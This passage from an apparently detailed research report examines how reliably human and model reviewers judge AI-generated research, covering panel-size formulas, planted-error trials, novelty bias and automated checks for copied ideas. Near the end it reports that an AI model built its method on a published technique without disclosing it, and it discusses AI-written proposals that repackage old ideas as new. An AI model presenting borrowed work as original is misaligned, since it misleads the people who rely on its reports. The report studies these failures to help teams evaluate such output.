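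reliability of the mean of k reviews = 1 / (1 + N/k) = k / (k + N)

This is the correlation to expect between the average ratings of two separate panels, each with k reviewers. Solving for k gives the panel size needed for a target reliability R, which is N × R / (1 − R). For a reliability of 0.8, this is four times N:

| Source of the estimate | One review | N | Three reviews | Reviews needed for 0.8 |
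|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals, mean of 48 studies | 0.34 | 1.94 | 0.61 | 8 |
| Journals, more weight on large studies | 0.23 | 3.35 | 0.47 | 14 |
| ICLR 2023 | 0.27 | 2.73 | 0.52 | 11 |
| ICLR 2027 | 0.19 | 4.21 | 0.42 | 17 |

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment provides a rough check on these numbers because it had real pairs of panels. Before discussion, the two panels' average scores correlated at 0.575. Huang found that papers there usually had four reviews. Putting both figures into the formula gives an N of about 3 and a single-review reliability of 0.25, close to the estimate for ICLR 2023.

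A conference cannot feasibly get 17 reviews for every paper. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of reviews for ICLR 2027 took about 188 working years, at three hours per review. Giving all 40,458 papers 17 reviews would take more than 1,000 working years. Arbuzov and colleagues instead propose a staged process that reserves full reviews for the leading papers.

Even a perfectly reliable panel can be wrong. In the ICLR model, "quality" means whatever a paper's reviewers agree on, including any taste or blind spot they all share. Suppose half of the variation in this shared judgement reflects correctness and half reflects fashion. The average of three reviews would correlate at 0.46 with correctness. Adding more reviewers could bring reliability arbitrarily close to 1, but the correlation with correctness could never exceed 0.71.

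### Why discussion can raise agreement and worsen selection

At most conferences, reviewers see one another's comments and the authors' reply before they give a final score. At ICLR in 2025, this process raised the correlation between two reviews of the same paper from 0.15 to 0.33. These observed correlations are lower than those in the ICLR table partly because they cover only papers that reached a decision. Most withdrawn papers had low scores, so the remaining papers are more alike.

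Reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5%. Reviewers whose rating was more than 2.5 points below the others' average raised it about half the time, while those at least 2.5 points above that average lowered theirs only 5% of the time.

Suppose paper A receives ratings of 8, 6 and 3, and paper B receives three 6s. B leads with an average of 6 to A's 5.7. During the discussion, the reviewer who gave A a 3 raises the rating to 6. A's average is now 6.7, which puts it ahead of B, and its reviewers agree more closely. If the 3 came from a misunderstanding, the ranking has improved. But that reviewer may have been the only one to notice that test answers had leaked into the training data, and may have given way because the others were not worried. In that case the ranking has got worse, and the final scores don't reflect the objection.

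Arbuzov and colleagues simulated what would happen if reviewers moved their ratings closer together without learning anything new about the paper. They created simulated papers with first-round ratings as noisy as the real ones. They then adjusted each rating by applying the change seen in a real rating that started at the same level and a similar distance from the other reviewers' ratings. With the 2025 data, agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%.

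The selection got worse because averaging works best when each reviewer contributes a separate opinion. A low rating carries some information about the paper, even if it is partly bad luck. When the reviewer who gave it moves towards the others, the average depends more on the others' opinions, and their errors have less chance to cancel out. Of the simulated papers that entered the selection after the rating changes, 32.5% belonged there, about what random choice would achieve, compared with 49.5% of the papers they displaced.

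None of this proves that the real discussions did harm. A good reply from the authors can correct a reviewer's mistake, and Arbuzov and colleagues say that how often this happened cannot be determined from public scores. But the NeurIPS experiment gives some reason to doubt that discussion mainly brought out facts about a paper. If it had, two committees discussing the same paper should have moved closer together, but the correlation between their average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586. Some authors put more effort into answering the committee they thought more likely to accept, which may have hidden a larger improvement.

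The 2014 experiment also suggests that agreement within a committee overstates agreement between committees. If half of the variation in individual scores is shared, as Cortes and Lawrence estimate, then by the formula above the average scores of two three-person committees should correlate at about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, possibly because reviewers on the same committee had influenced one another. Huang found a similar gap when testing a model of final ICLR scores against NeurIPS 2021. The model predicted that committees would disagree on 21.9% of the papers that reached a decision, but they disagreed on 26.6%. Huang attributes this to scores converging during discussion, which the model incorrectly counts as agreement about quality.

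### How many planted errors reviewers find

Agreement about merit is weak evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted any paper that either committee supported, unless it had a fatal flaw. Only four of the 203 disputed papers were rejected for such a flaw, so most of the disagreement was about whether the work was good enough. Still, each of those four had passed one full committee, and one had been selected for special mention. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

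These are only the flaws that somebody noticed. To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know how many errors a paper contains, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Smith (1997), then the editor of the *BMJ*, adds in *Peer review* that nobody spotted more than five of the errors and that 16% spotted none.

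The experiment also tested two popular reforms: hiding the authors' names from reviewers and asking reviewers to sign their reports. Neither affected how many weaknesses reviewers found, but hiding the names made reviewers less likely to recommend rejection.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues describe a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Each reviewer received three test papers over several months, each containing nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third (29% to 33%).

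That rate applies to individual errors. A reviewer who misses six of nine major errors can still reject the paper because of the other three, and most reviewers did reject these papers. The rate matters more for an AI-generated report, which may have only one serious flaw, such as a leak between training and test data. Suppose that half of 1,000 results contain one such flaw, and that a reviewer flags 30% of the flawed results and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. The reviewer accepts 350 flawed results and 400 sound ones, so 47% of the accepted results are flawed, only slightly less than the 50% before review.

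Some errors are harder to find than others, which limits how much adding reviewers helps. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial most often noticed biased randomisation, a standard fault in which the method of assigning patients to treatments favours one group. They were worse at finding errors about the study's context. The table compares two hypothetical papers on which a single reviewer finds 30% of the errors on average. In one, all the errors are equally hard to find, while in the other, half are easy (each found by 55% of reviewers) and half are hard (each found by 5%).

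| Independent reviewers | Errors found, equal difficulty | Errors found, half easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% |

Ten reviewers find nearly all the easy errors in the second paper but only 40% of the hard ones. Adding reviewers will not catch any errors that no reviewer knows to look for.

### Does training help?

Training had a small effect that was gone within six months. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), some of the *BMJ* reviewers attended a workshop, others received a self-taught course, and a control group got neither. On the first paper after training, the two trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, while the control group found 2.13.

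The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84%, against 76% in the control group). This was the right recommendation, since all the papers were badly flawed. But the trial included no sound papers, so it could not measure the false alarm rate, and it is unclear whether training made the reviewers better at spotting flaws or just harsher.

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten randomised trials up to April 2022, reached a similar conclusion. In the one trial that measured error detection, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers. Training had small or uncertain effects on agreement between reviewers. Cochrane has little confidence in most of this evidence, because the trials were small and it is unclear how well they measured review quality. The *BMJ* trial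 tested only short training, and Schroter and colleagues say the value of longer training still needs to be studied.

Giving reviewers a narrower task looks more promising. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested this on about 120 reports of medical trials. Trained junior researchers using an online tool based on a standard reporting checklist identified inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. The tool checks whether a paper gives the information it should, which is easier than judging whether the results are right. Merely reminding reviewers about checklists seems to achieve little, since reminder emails had almost no effect on how complete the published reports were in two trials that Cochrane reviewed.

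### Time pressure and trust in machines

Reviewers of AI-generated research may have to work fast. At NeurIPS in 2014, reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter and gave higher scores, although the reviewers were less confident. If haste makes reviewers lenient, they will let through more work that has flaws. But late reviewers may differ from punctual ones in other ways. Cortes and Lawrence, who had two committees review the same papers, could not tell whether late reviews reduced agreement between them because the experiment was too small.

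In the ICLR ratings, reviewers' disagreements about individual papers did not grow between 2023 and 2025, even though the number of reviewed papers more than doubled. Reviewers' stated confidence also stayed the same. This is weak evidence about how often reviewers make errors, because two hurried reviewers who both skip the appendix may well give a paper the same score.

Reviewers may also rely too heavily on a machine that has already checked the work, for example by checking less carefully once it has approved a result. This tendency is called automation bias. Suppose a model reviewer flags 60% of flawed results and a person working alone would flag 30%. If they catch flaws independently, together they flag 72%. If the person accepts whatever the model accepts, the total stays at 60%. The planted-error trials can't show how strong this effect would be, because their reviewers didn't see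 a machine's assessment.

### Applying the figures to alignment research

All these measurements come from general machine learning, medicine and research funding, so we should not expect the exact numbers to hold for alignment. N depends on both the reviewers and the work under review. In the August study of automated researchers, 98% of the agents' methods against sycophancy used the same published technique. Even excellent reviewers might struggle to rank such similar methods, just as ICLR's reviewers found it harder to separate papers that had bunched together.

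The formula carries over, provided the reviewers work independently. An alignment team can estimate its N by having two people rate the same reports separately and calculating the correlation between their ratings. It can measure its detection rate by planting errors, as the medical journals did.

How well reviewers do will probably depend on the kind of claim. The medical reviewers had only a manuscript, whereas two people who rerun an agent's code on the same data should get nearly the same score. Safety claims require much more judgement, so agreement about them is likely to be closer to the conference figures. A safety claim can also be wrong because the benchmarks don't match real use, and the *BMJ* reviewers were bad at finding such errors of context.

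## Do reviewers undervalue new ideas or overrate ideas that only look new?

The *BMJ* reviewers often missed errors about a study's context, and novelty depends entirely on context, since an idea is new only in relation to earlier work. Reviewers can misjudge novelty by marking an idea down because it is new (a novelty penalty) or by believing an idea is new when somebody has already published it (false novelty).

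Good ideas are lost when reviewers penalize novelty, and time and credit are wasted when they mistake old ideas for new ones. The same reviewer can make both errors, because the first depends on what they value and the second on what they have read. The evidence that reviewers penalize novelty is strongest for research proposals and weak for finished papers. In the best-known experiment on AI-generated ideas, experts rated them as more novel than human ideas, but the difference disappeared after people carried out the ideas.

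### A grant competition run as an experiment

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for new hypotheses about endocrine disease and received 150 short proposals, each by a single author. Each of 142 faculty members scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, for a total of 2,130 scores. They did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

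A professional librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical subject terms, about 12 on average. A proposal with 12 terms has 66 pairs of terms. The team measured novelty as the share of a proposal's pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million articles, and ranked the proposals by that share.

In an earlier version of the paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points, or 7 places out of 150. In the final version, the most novel proposal scores an estimated 2.67 points out of 10 lower than the least novel. Scores rose with novelty up to a point, and the penalty comes from the most novel fifth of proposals.

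This estimate uses only the 689 of 2,130 pairs for which the team had details of the author's record. With about 14 evaluators per proposal, those pairs cover roughly 49 proposals. The estimate also depends on statistical controls for topic, author and presentation. Without them, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, which is within the margin of error. Boudreau and colleagues reply that the controls are needed to compare like with like, and that adding more does not weaken the result. They may be right, but the finding needs to be replicated because it depends so heavily on the controls and comes from so few proposals.

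Even if the penalty is real, it could be deserved, since very novel ideas may fail more often. Boudreau and colleagues cannot rule this out, although they estimate that doubts about feasibility explain only a minority of the penalty. They think experts misjudge ideas outside their own knowledge. Self-interest looks like a less likely explanation, because evaluators protecting their own work should have been hardest on novel proposals in their own field, and they were not.

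The finding that evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own field is more secure, because the team assigned evaluators at random. Those who had never published on endocrine disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. On a finer measure, which compared a proposal's subject terms with those of the evaluator's papers, the most distant evaluators scored proposals about a point higher than the closest. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more flaws. Ranking each proposal by its closest evaluator's score alone would have moved it 32 places on average, though part of that movement is noise from relying on one person.

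### Slow recognition after publication

Novel papers may also take longer to find an audience. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tracked citations to about 1.06 million papers published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and weighted each new pair by how closely related the journals were. Only 11% of papers had any new pair. They classed the top 1% in each field as highly novel.

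Over 14 years, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds than comparable papers of reaching the most-cited 1% of their field. They were less likely to be in that group during the first three years, and more likely only from the fourth. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain this advantage. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited. Leading journals may have rejected them, or their authors may have chosen to submit elsewhere. Data on published papers can't distinguish between these explanations.

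Delayed recognition makes reviewers hard to grade. Anyone who compares their decisions with citations two or three years later will count some correct votes for novel work as mistakes. Even the seven years that Cortes and Lawrence allowed would be too short for moderately novel papers.

### Why journals may reward novelty

In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analysed 27,323 accepted and rejected submissions to 49 journals (*Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals) and found no sign of a penalty for novelty. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the journals accepted the most novel fifth of papers 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth.

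Most of this preference came from editors. Reviewers were roughly neutral overall, though those at the physics journals slightly favoured novel papers. Among papers with equally positive reviews, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often, and 18 points more often at *Cell*. Reviewers disagreed no more about novel papers than about others.

The journals favored conventional papers even more strongly. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured novelty by a paper's most unusual pairs of cited journals and conventionality by its typical pairs, so a paper can score high on both. The most conventional fifth of papers had a 19.9-point advantage over the least conventional fifth. Papers generally did best when they included an unusual pair among otherwise conventional ones.

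The data leave out many rejected papers, including about half of *Cell*'s, because the team could measure novelty only for work that was later published. If the most novel rejected papers were also the least likely to find another journal, the results would overstate how much journals favor novelty. Teplitskiy and colleagues consider a severe bias unlikely, partly because novelty also predicted acceptance in a group of *Cell* papers whose original submissions they had. Some older evidence also suggests that journals favor novelty. *The Dynamic Interest in Topics within the Biomedical Scientific Community* reports that the first papers on a new topic often appear in high-impact journals.

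Grant reviewers may favor novel ideas less than journals do because only journals see results. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers who like surprising findings still turn down surprising proposals. Suppose a reviewer gives a novel idea a 10% chance of being right and a conventional idea 60%. The conventional idea is the better bet at the proposal stage. Now suppose each idea has results that are 50 times as likely if the idea is right as if it is wrong. The reviewer's confidence rises from 10% to 85% in the novel idea and from 60% to 99% in the conventional one. The results changed the reviewer's mind far more about the novel idea, so a reviewer who values surprise will now prefer the novel paper.

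The measures of novelty also differ. Boudreau and colleagues looked for pairs of subjects that had never appeared together, while Teplitskiy and colleagues looked for pairs of journals that are cited together less often than chance would predict. In the grant experiment, moderate novelty helped proposals and only extreme novelty hurt them. Most of the papers in the journals' most novel fifth may be ones that the grant evaluators would have liked too.

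None of these measures examines the idea itself. If an agent rediscovers a training trick from 2019 and describes it with an unusual mix of terms and references, all three could count it as novel.

### AI ideas that seemed newer than human ones

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared untested research ideas from people and from a language model. Forty-nine researchers each proposed a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now several generations old, wrote 49 proposals on the same topics, and one of the authors picked a third set of 49 by hand from the agent's output. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and in a small test, experts could not tell the AI ideas from the human ones. The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from.

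On a 10-point scale for novelty, the AI ideas selected by the agent itself averaged 5.64, those selected by a person averaged 5.81, and the human ideas averaged 4.84. The agent's selection did not score significantly higher overall than the human ideas (4.85 against 4.68). But reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and barely with feasibility (0.10), so an idea's overall score was tied much more closely to seeming new than to seeming practical.

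The comparison favoured the AI. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that the agent sampled many ideas, whereas each person contributed one. The agent wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and then ranked them. Most of the researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it near the middle of their own past ideas (in the top 43%). Reviewer agreement was also low, at 56% on a test where guessing would give 50%.

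AI ideas also don't seem newer than human ideas in every field. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), online raters scored product ideas from 0% ("not at all novel") to 100% ("extremely novel"). Human ideas averaged 40.6% and GPT-4's averaged 36.7%.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

A high novelty score could mean that the AI ideas really were newer or only looked newer. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, partly tested this by having people carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 24 from the AI and 19 from people, to 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. A panel of 58 reviewers then wrote 181 reviews, again without knowing the source.

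| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up below the human ideas on all four, but none of those final differences is significant when each idea's scores are averaged into one. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but leaves open whether the human ideas were better. Lucky first scores probably don't explain the larger fall, because the team assigned ideas at random instead of picking the top scorers.

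The fall in novelty scores is puzzling, because carrying out an idea doesn't make it less new. The researchers had to keep the proposed method and could change only the details of the experiments. On the second review form, a 6 meant that an idea differed enough from earlier work to justify a new paper, and a 5 meant that the differences were very incremental. The AI ideas' scores fell from just below 6 to just below 5, while the human ideas scored just below 5 both times.

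Reviewers may have seen from the finished work how little some methods added. One found that an AI idea named "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Or disappointing results may have made reviewers less generous about everything, including novelty. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. Experts weren't told to look for copied ideas in either study, and doing so would be a more direct test of false novelty.

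An idea's novelty score before the work was a poor predictor of its score afterward, with a correlation of −0.02 for AI ideas and −0.08 for human ones. These figures are imprecise because there were so few ideas, but they don't support choosing proposals by how new they seem.

Some of the early excitement was about plans that were too expensive to carry out. One reviewer was impressed by an AI proposal that included a study of native speakers of several languages. The researcher who executed the proposal used a language model instead of the speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced human evaluations in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. Leaving those six out did not change the main result, so they explain only a little of the gap.

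### Why old ideas pass as new

Reviewers can accept a false claim of novelty after finding no close match, but to refute it they have to produce the earlier paper. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for model reviewers, shows the effect of this imbalance. It checked reviewers' claims against the literature and found stronger support for "novel" verdicts than for "not novel" ones, among both human and model reviewers.

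Reviewers may also rely on surface cues. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that papers that cite a larger share of recent work receive higher scores for the novelty of their findings. Some of those papers may really have newer ideas, but an agent can easily add recent references to an old idea. Using a model to judge novelty is not a simple fix. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) found that some automatic checks reject nearly all new ideas, and *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) reports that others classify old ideas as new when the few papers they retrieve don't fully match.

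### Both errors in a pile of 1,000 proposals

Suppose a team has 1,000 equally sound AI-generated proposals, of which 100 are very new, 600 are modest advances, and 300 repeat published ideas in new words. The modest ideas average 5 out of 10, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.7, the same as in the grant experiment.

The very new ideas lose 0.8 points, roughly the penalty that Boudreau and colleagues' estimate implies for one standard deviation of novelty. The repeats gain 0.8 points, the size of the novelty gap in Si and colleagues' first study. With one reviewer per proposal, the team keeps every proposal that scores above 7. With four independent reviewers, it keeps those that average above 6, which lets through the same number of modest ideas as the one-reviewer cutoff.

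| Proposals | Average score | Kept with one reviewer | Kept with four reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very new (100) | 4.2 | 5 | 2 |
| Modest advances (600) | 5.0 | 72 | 72 |
| Repeats (300) | 5.8 | 72 | 122 |

A single reviewer who made neither error would have kept 12 of the very new ideas and none of the repeats. With one reviewer who makes both errors, almost half of the ideas the team keeps are old, and with four such reviewers the share rises to 62%. Averaging their scores removes the luck that lets a few very new ideas through, but not the biases the reviewers share. The sizes of the two biases are assumptions, and the bonus for repeats would apply in full only if the team chose ideas mainly for their novelty.

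Reviewers are most likely to undervalue sound ideas that combine subjects for the first time and have no results yet. Ideas scored by specialists in their own field are also at a disadvantage when they compete with proposals scored by outsiders. An expert on sycophancy, for example, may give a sycophancy proposal a point less than a colleague from another area would. Boudreau and colleagues suggest correcting scores for each evaluator's severity and distance from the topic. Replacing the specialists with more generous outsiders would be a poor solution, because outsiders are probably less likely to know the earlier paper that an idea repeats.

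Familiar ideas are most likely to pass when they have new names and recent references, especially if the agent submits them many times. The agent in Si and colleagues' first study wrote about 20 versions of each distinct idea. If 20 versions of one old idea go to 20 different reviewers, and each has the 24% chance of acceptance in the table, the chance that at least one is accepted is over 99%. Si and colleagues avoided this by removing near-duplicates before the review.

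Since agents can run experiments cheaply, a team could also put off judging the strangest proposals until agents have tried them. Good results could persuade reviewers who are sceptical of a novel idea, and poor results may expose ideas that merely sounded good. The trials have to be fair, though, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up promising ideas after small, weak experiments.

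## How can a claim of novelty be checked against earlier work?

Reviewers who rate how new an idea seems can miss an old idea presented with new names and recent references. A more direct check is to look for an earlier paper with the same idea, which can settle the question if one is found. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for earlier sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found heavy borrowing in 12 of them, and the researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed this. Automated checks missed roughly a third to a half of deliberate copies, mostly because the search didn't find the original. A claim of novelty therefore remains open when a search finds nothing.

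### The check, step by step

*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the whole check, and people could follow the same steps by hand. The team has run the system on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026.

The first step is to split the work into separate claims. Suppose an agent reports that it made a model less power-seeking by training it on pairs of the model's own answers. The training objective, the way of building the data, the use against power-seeking and the finding that it works could each be new or already published. OpenNovelty uses a language model to state a paper's main task in 5 to 15 words and list one to three claimed contributions. It describes the task in the field's general vocabulary and avoids names that the paper introduces, because an earlier paper on the same idea won't contain them.

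The system then writes one main search query and two paraphrases for the task and for each contribution, which makes 6 to 12 queries per paper. For a paper on training language model agents to carry out long tasks, one query uses the phrase "multi-turn reinforcement learning" and another uses "multi-step RL". The searches for that paper returned 2,328 results, which filtering reduced to 73 different papers. The filters remove the paper itself and anything published after it. The filtering does not use citation counts, since the closest match may be a month old and have no citations yet.

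The model then compares the full text of the paper with that of each candidate, one at a time. For each contribution, it decides whether the candidate can refute the claim of novelty, cannot refute it, or leaves the matter unclear. To refute a claim, the model has to quote a passage from each paper, and a program checks that both quotes appear in the papers.

The last step is to record the closest match and how the new work differs from it. In the example, the system wrote that one earlier paper trained agents in a single environment, whereas the new work covers web navigation, games and physical tasks. A reader can then decide whether that difference deserves a new paper. If the search finds no close match, the record should still list the queries and databases used, so that the next person can try something else.

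OpenNovelty cannot reliably compare equations, and it does not read figures, tables or algorithm listings. Authors could also avoid a match by describing their work vaguely. Zhang and colleagues have not yet measured how often its verdicts are right, though they plan to build a benchmark from cases where human reviewers cited specific earlier work against a paper.

### Why an empty search proves little

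Zhang and colleagues tell users that "cannot refute" means only that the system found no conflicting work within its search. The verdict is weaker still because OpenNovelty also gives it to partial overlaps and to cases where the model labels a paper as refuting the claim but the program cannot verify the quotes. Zhang and colleagues chose this because they think a false accusation harms authors more than a missed match does. That is reasonable for a conference, but a team sorting ideas from its own agents has no author to protect, so it could send the doubtful cases to a person instead.

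### Thirteen experts who looked for copying

A search that finds no earlier work is stronger evidence of novelty when fewer of the ideas being checked are old and when the search would catch more of the old ones. Gupta and Pruthi estimate both proportions, though from models that are now several generations old.

Most of the 50 documents were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the code from Si and colleagues' first study of AI ideas. The sample also included ten papers from The AI Scientist, an early automated research system, and four example proposals that Si and colleagues had published. The experts, all active in language research, chose documents in their own areas and scored them from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method of one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three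 earlier papers without credit.

Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the source papers' authors and adjusted the scores based on their replies. Seven documents kept a score of 5 and five kept a 4, together 24% of the total. Including cases where the researchers could not reach the authors raises the share to 36%.

One of the copies was a proposal that Si and colleagues had published as an example. It described a way to measure a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which an earlier paper had called a "weighted adjacency matrix". Each part of the proposed method matched a part of that paper. The reviewers in the original study had not noticed, probably because they were asked to rate the idea, not to look for its source.

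Telling experts to presume copying may make them too ready to find it. In four cases, the source paper's authors lowered the score by two points or more. Those authors may have been biased too, since some people would like to think that an AI had copied them. The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison, so we don't know how much borrowing the same experts would have found in their colleagues' work. On the other hand, the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources.

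An automatic filter had already screened the proposals. For each one, it searched the academic database Semantic Scholar, picked the ten most similar papers and asked Claude whether the proposal was substantially the same as any of them. The filter removed only about 1% of proposals. Every document that the experts scored 5 had passed a check of this kind.

### Where the copies slip through

To find out why such filters fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers. They then tested whether models could recognise the copies under three conditions:

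| What the model had to work with | Copies caught by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Copies caught by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-4o's score in the last row is probably high because GPT-4o wrote the copies. Two other tools, the literature search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin, caught none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi tried on them. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the test measured detection rates but not false alarms. Real cases are probably harder to detect, because each test proposal had a single source.

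A check catches a copy only if the search finds the source and the comparison then recognises it:

share of copies caught = share of sources found × share of found sources recognised

Assuming the comparison works equally well on the papers the search finds, Claude's search found about 58% of the sources (51.3 / 88.8) and GPT-4o's found about 77% (68.5 / 89.0). So the search was the weaker step for both models.

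Suppose a team has 1,000 proposals, of which 250 are copies, roughly the proportion that the experts confirmed. If the check never flags an original idea by mistake, the results are:

| Sources found by the search | Found sources recognised | Copies caught | Copies among the proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 90 of 250 | 160 of 910 (18%) |
| 60% | 90% | 135 of 250 | 115 of 865 (13%) |
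| 60% | 100% | 150 of 250 | 100 of 850 (12%) |
| 80% | 90% | 180 of 250 | 70 of 820 (9%) |

In the second row, passing the check lowers the chance that a proposal is a copy from 25% to 13%. A better search reduces that chance further than a perfect comparison does, which barely changes it.

Repeating a search in different words can find sources that the first search missed. Two independent searches that each find 60% of sources would together find 84%. But searches of the same database aren't independent. If the database lacks a fifth of the sources, no rewording can find more than 80% of them, and the team would do better to search somewhere else.

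### Do newer systems copy less?

Multi-step systems may reduce copying, but the evidence so far doesn't show it. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026) compared five ways of generating research proposals with newer models. Two of the more elaborate systems, Google's Co-Scientist and a process built on Gemini 3 Pro, received an average novelty rating of 4.17 out of 5. A simpler process, in which a model drafts a plan and criticises it, received 2.17. Saraogi and colleagues take this as evidence that multi-step systems can reduce copying.

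That conclusion goes too far, because six experts rated five proposals each and nobody searched for sources. High novelty ratings are also poor evidence against copying. Si and colleagues' reviewers rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones without noticing that one of the published examples was a copy. No published study appears to have repeated Gupta and Pruthi's check on current models. Undisclosed borrowing still occurs. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra built its method on a partial reconstruction of a published technique without disclosing it.

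### How readily reviewers call work novel

Several groups have compared automated novelty checks with human reviewers. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that collects the papers a submission cites, searches for others it should have cited, and compares the submission with the 20 closest. On 182 submissions to ICLR 2025, the system's conclusions about novelty agreed with a human reviewer's 75.3% of the time. Two human reviewers agreed with each other 62.8% of the time.

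When the system disagreed with people, it usually rated the work as more novel than they did (16.3% of comparisons, against 3.0% in the other direction). The agreement figure may also be too high, because Afzal and colleagues wrote the system's instructions after studying the human reviews of the same 182 papers used in the test. The same model, GPT-4.1, wrote the system's assessments, condensed the human reviews into the reference answers, and judged whether the two matched.

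The benchmark *PRISM* shows that model reviewers can call work novel more often or less often than human reviewers do. Across 600 conference papers, a system called SEA described the work as novel in 83% of its statements about novelty. Human reviewers did so in 62%, and another system, DeepReview, in 41%. DeepReview was the only one of the five specialised systems tested that searched the literature. Searching may have lowered its percentage, but the systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

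SEA also scored highest on how well the literature supported its statements about novelty (0.854, against 0.802 for people). Its tendency to call work novel probably helped, since "novel" verdicts are easier to support. The benchmark's own search recovered only 34% of the works that reviewers had cited, and auditors judged the evidence sufficient for just 17% of the statements. The ranking of the systems changed when the auditors removed passages that were not about novelty. These results show how often each reviewer calls work novel, but not which reviewer is right.

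In *NovBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,684 papers from a language research conference. They gave each model the sentences from a paper's introduction that describe its novelty and asked for an assessment. They then compared the mix of positive, neutral and negative comments with that of the human reviewers. GPT-4o made about as many positive comments as the humans but fewer negative ones. A version of SEA made far more negative comments than the humans, the opposite of what another version did in PRISM. Whether a model leans positive or negative evidently depends on the task and the version, so a team should measure this on its own material.

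Giving the models retrieved literature did not reliably help. On a scale where 1 means the same mix of comments as people, GPT-5 improved from 0.48 to 0.65, while CycleReviewer-70B, a model trained on peer reviews, fell from 0.63 to 0.49. Wu and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text may mislead the models. Even the best model covered only about 27% of the points that human reviewers made about novelty. The task was difficult because the models saw only the authors' own account of what was new, and an author who has renamed an old method will not mention it there.

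All three studies use human opinions or an incomplete search as their standard. A team could get a clearer answer by planting disguised copies of known papers among its agents' proposals, as Gupta and Pruthi did, and counting how many the reviewer catches. To estimate the false alarm rate, it would also need ideas for which experts have searched thoroughly and found no match.

### Old methods for alignment failures

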